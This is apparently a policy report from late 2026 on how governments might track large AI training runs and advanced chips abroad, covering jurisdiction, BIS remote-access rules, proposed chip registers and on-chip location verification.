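The requirement to report large computing clusters in Biden's 2023 order would have covered companies that use their own chips, unlike a rule for cloud providers. Colossus 2's peak speed is 11 to 23 times the order's threshold, depending on the number format, so SpaceX would have had to report the site. Its report would have added little to what Epoch AI has published, but the same requirement could have revealed a 100-megawatt site that no researcher had noticed.

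### Whose law applies to chips abroad

Up to four countries may have some claim over a training run abroad: the home countries of the developer, the hosting company and the chip's designer, and the country where the data center is located. US export rules can still apply to American chips when they pass from one foreign owner to another, which gives the US government some control in places where it otherwise has little authority.

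| Arrangement | Whose law applies | What US officials can demand in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US developer renting abroad | US law for the developer; local law for the data center | The developer's records, and the host's if it is an American company |
| Foreign developer renting abroad from a US company | US law for the host; local law for the data center; the developer's home law | The host's records in an investigation; a license for some Chinese customers |
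| Foreign developer on a foreign provider | Local law and the developer's home law; US export law if the chips are American | A license for some Chinese customers, and little else |

The reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024 would still have applied if SSI had trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia. If the host were Google, US investigators could also use legal process to get Google's billing records, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American cloud companies to hand over customer records they control, even those stored abroad. If the host were a Malaysian company, investigators would normally need the Malaysian government's help, which could take longer than the training run.

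In November, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Analysts could use those figures to estimate the maximum size of a training run, but not to identify the customer.

When a foreign developer rents from an American company, the US government can at least question the host. ServerNews' *Безоблачно* mentions a 2024 report that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had rented advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle. The Commerce Department's unfinished rule on foreign customers would have required large enough training runs to be reported, though a contract with a cloud company's Singapore subsidiary might have avoided that requirement. No such requirement is in force today, so a French developer could train a very large model in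 an American company's Singapore data center without either company having to tell the US government.

Washington has the least power when neither the compute provider nor its customer is American. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation into INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was worth around $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. At 34 percent utilization, the chips would take about ten months to perform 10^26 operations. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained models in Southeast Asia too.

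If a Chinese developer trains on Huawei's chips in China, American officials can't demand anything from either company. They would have to rely on intelligence and the kind of outside evidence that Epoch AI collected on Horinger.

### How US rules on rented chips changed

For nearly two decades, American cloud companies understood that renting out computing power was not an export. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a provider of such a service ships nothing to the customer. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

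BIS tightened the export rules in October 2023 to stop shipments of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS did not say whether a chip in Malaysia counted as "for" a Chinese company that rented it.

The Biden administration's much broader AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license to send advanced chips to most of the world and limited how many chips many countries could receive. It would also have restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Cloud companies could have gotten broad permission to build abroad if they met security conditions and reported to BIS, which would have given the government regular information about many overseas chips.

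BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, most of which was due to apply two days later. In guidance published at the same time, it warned that suppliers might need a license if they knew that a cloud provider would use their chips to train models for a Chinese company and that the models would support weapons programs or military intelligence. Training an ordinary commercial model did not clearly require a license. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the result as a period in which Chinese companies could not buy the best chips but apparently could rent them.

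Congress began to close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

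The administration then moved ahead without the Senate. In mid-November, BIS (2026) issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply covered chips to a data center anywhere if the supplier knows the center will provide substantial computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "substantial" is about 750 H100s, and INF Tech's chips would have come to nearly eight times that. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work, so a customer can't avoid the threshold by spreading a job over several sites.

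Some of the duties resemble know-your-customer checks. A supplier must find out whether a foreign data center checks who owns its customers, and keep records of what it learns. If the data center won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the problem before shipping. A data center that already has its chips needs a license to start renting them to a restricted customer, and those that currently have such customers have 90 days to get one.

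The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos a user sees. These systems increasingly use the same kind of neural network as language models, so a host may have trouble telling from hardware readings whether a customer qualifies for the exemption.

The remote-access rule targets Chinese access and reveals little about other unreleased models. It doesn't require a report on an American or French lab's training run, however large. A small exception comes from new license requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies with US headquarters can be exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. BIS could therefore receive a report if an American lab shipped chips to its own data center in Malaysia, but not if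 it shipped them to one in Tennessee.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's lawyers note that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, which will surprise companies that relied on its earlier advice.

In early December 2026, the main measures stood as follows:

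| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced; BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
| Remote-access rule | In force since November 19, with public comments open until January 19, 2027 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House but not the Senate |
| Chip Security Act | Approved for inclusion in the annual defense bill, but not yet law |
| AI Overwatch Act | Approved for inclusion in the same bill, but not yet law |

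The Chip Security Act would require chip makers to track the location of advanced chips, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports. The White House added provisions on Chinese access through overseas data centers to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On December 3, the last senator whose approval the bills needed agreed to include them in the defense package, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, so both bills have a good chance of becoming law.

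### Giving owners the same duties as cloud providers

For companies that own their data centers, the most direct solution is Heim and colleagues' proposal to treat the data center division as the provider and the AI lab as the customer. The division would record the lab's chip-hours and report any run above the threshold.

This would need a new law. It would also need an outside check, since both divisions answer to the same executives. An auditor could compare the division's log with the number of chips and the electricity bill. Scher and Thiergart describe a version in which the owner logs all its chips' work, inspectors rerun some of the logged jobs to verify them, and the owner shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

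At the largest sites, the log would have to be almost complete to rule out a hidden reportable run. Colossus 2 needs about 36 hours to perform 10^26 operations, which is 1.7 percent of a 90-day quarter. An owner that could account for 98 percent of its chip-hours could still have hidden one in the other 2 percent. Raising the threshold would help, as would requiring an explanation for any large group of chips that worked together, but ordinary testing and hardware faults could easily produce a 2 percent gap.

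Owners would probably object to the staff time and the risk of a leak, the same reasons business groups gave BIS in 2024. They could add that rerunning a job exposes code and data, which reporting total chip-hours does not. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the reruns in a data center that both sides trust, but building one would be difficult.

### Registers of chips and agreements between countries

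In 2024, Chaudhry proposed to BIS a national register that would record who has each large batch of chips and where. It would cover both owners and renters, and officials could use it to find data centers missing from satellite surveys. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for hidden buildings, partly because a developer can connect several modest sites into one large cluster. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so officials could start counting them at the factory.

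Counting chips doesn't require new technology, but inspectors would need permission to enter data centers, and the register would have to track resales, repairs and scrapped machines. Owners would also have to declare chips they bought before the register began. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025.

Smugglers would not declare their chips. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer, in *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, that some illegal shipments contain 10,000 GPUs. These shipments often pass through shell companies that disappear after the sale, so a register would list the last honest owner but not where the chips went next.

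A national register or reporting duty also applies only within that country unless others adopt something similar. Heim and colleagues warn that AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. An agreement between governments would need a common threshold, a common way of counting operations, and rules on who may see the reports. A French ministry that rents computing from Google, for example, may not want Google to report that use to the US government, and Google would not want to lose the ministry's business.

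Agreement would be easier if most of the chips were in a few countries. Scher and Thiergart note that export controls help keep them there, and so reduce the number of governments that need to cooperate. But governments excluded by these controls might reasonably ask why they should accept inspections too.

### Checks built into the chips

A register would be much harder to evade if a chip's location could be verified. In the usual method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 500 kilometers away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out China. A slow reply proves much less, because the cause could be either distance or ordinary network delay.

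The Chip Security Act would not require this method. Companies could also use inspections or sworn statements, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip makers, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that Nvidia could meet the requirements. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

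Nvidia has since voluntarily done part of what the bill calls for. Just before Congress questioned its chief executive in December, the company said it would require certain foreign cloud providers to use its location technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. It has also said it will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies, which means it has to find out who rents GPUs from its customers.

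Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make another device answer from the approved location. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. Most of the hardware checks they examine need years of further research. One of the more promising checks would put a secure processor beside each chip to compare the chip's work with what the owner had declared. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

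Location checks would add almost nothing to what outsiders know about Colossus 2, whose address is public. They would be more useful if SSI sent some of its new Nvidia systems to Israel, where it has an office, without announcing the move. Even then, Nvidia would learn where the chips were but not what SSI was training on them.

Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require advanced chips to verify a license before they could operate. A government could then refuse to license a large cluster until its owner had reported the planned training run, and the rule would apply to owners and renters alike. O'Gara and colleagues see licensing as an option if the risks become serious enough, but warn that governments could use badly designed hardware checks for surveillance or to suppress legitimate work. Foreign buyers would also worry that the US government could disable their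 chips by refusing to renew their licenses.
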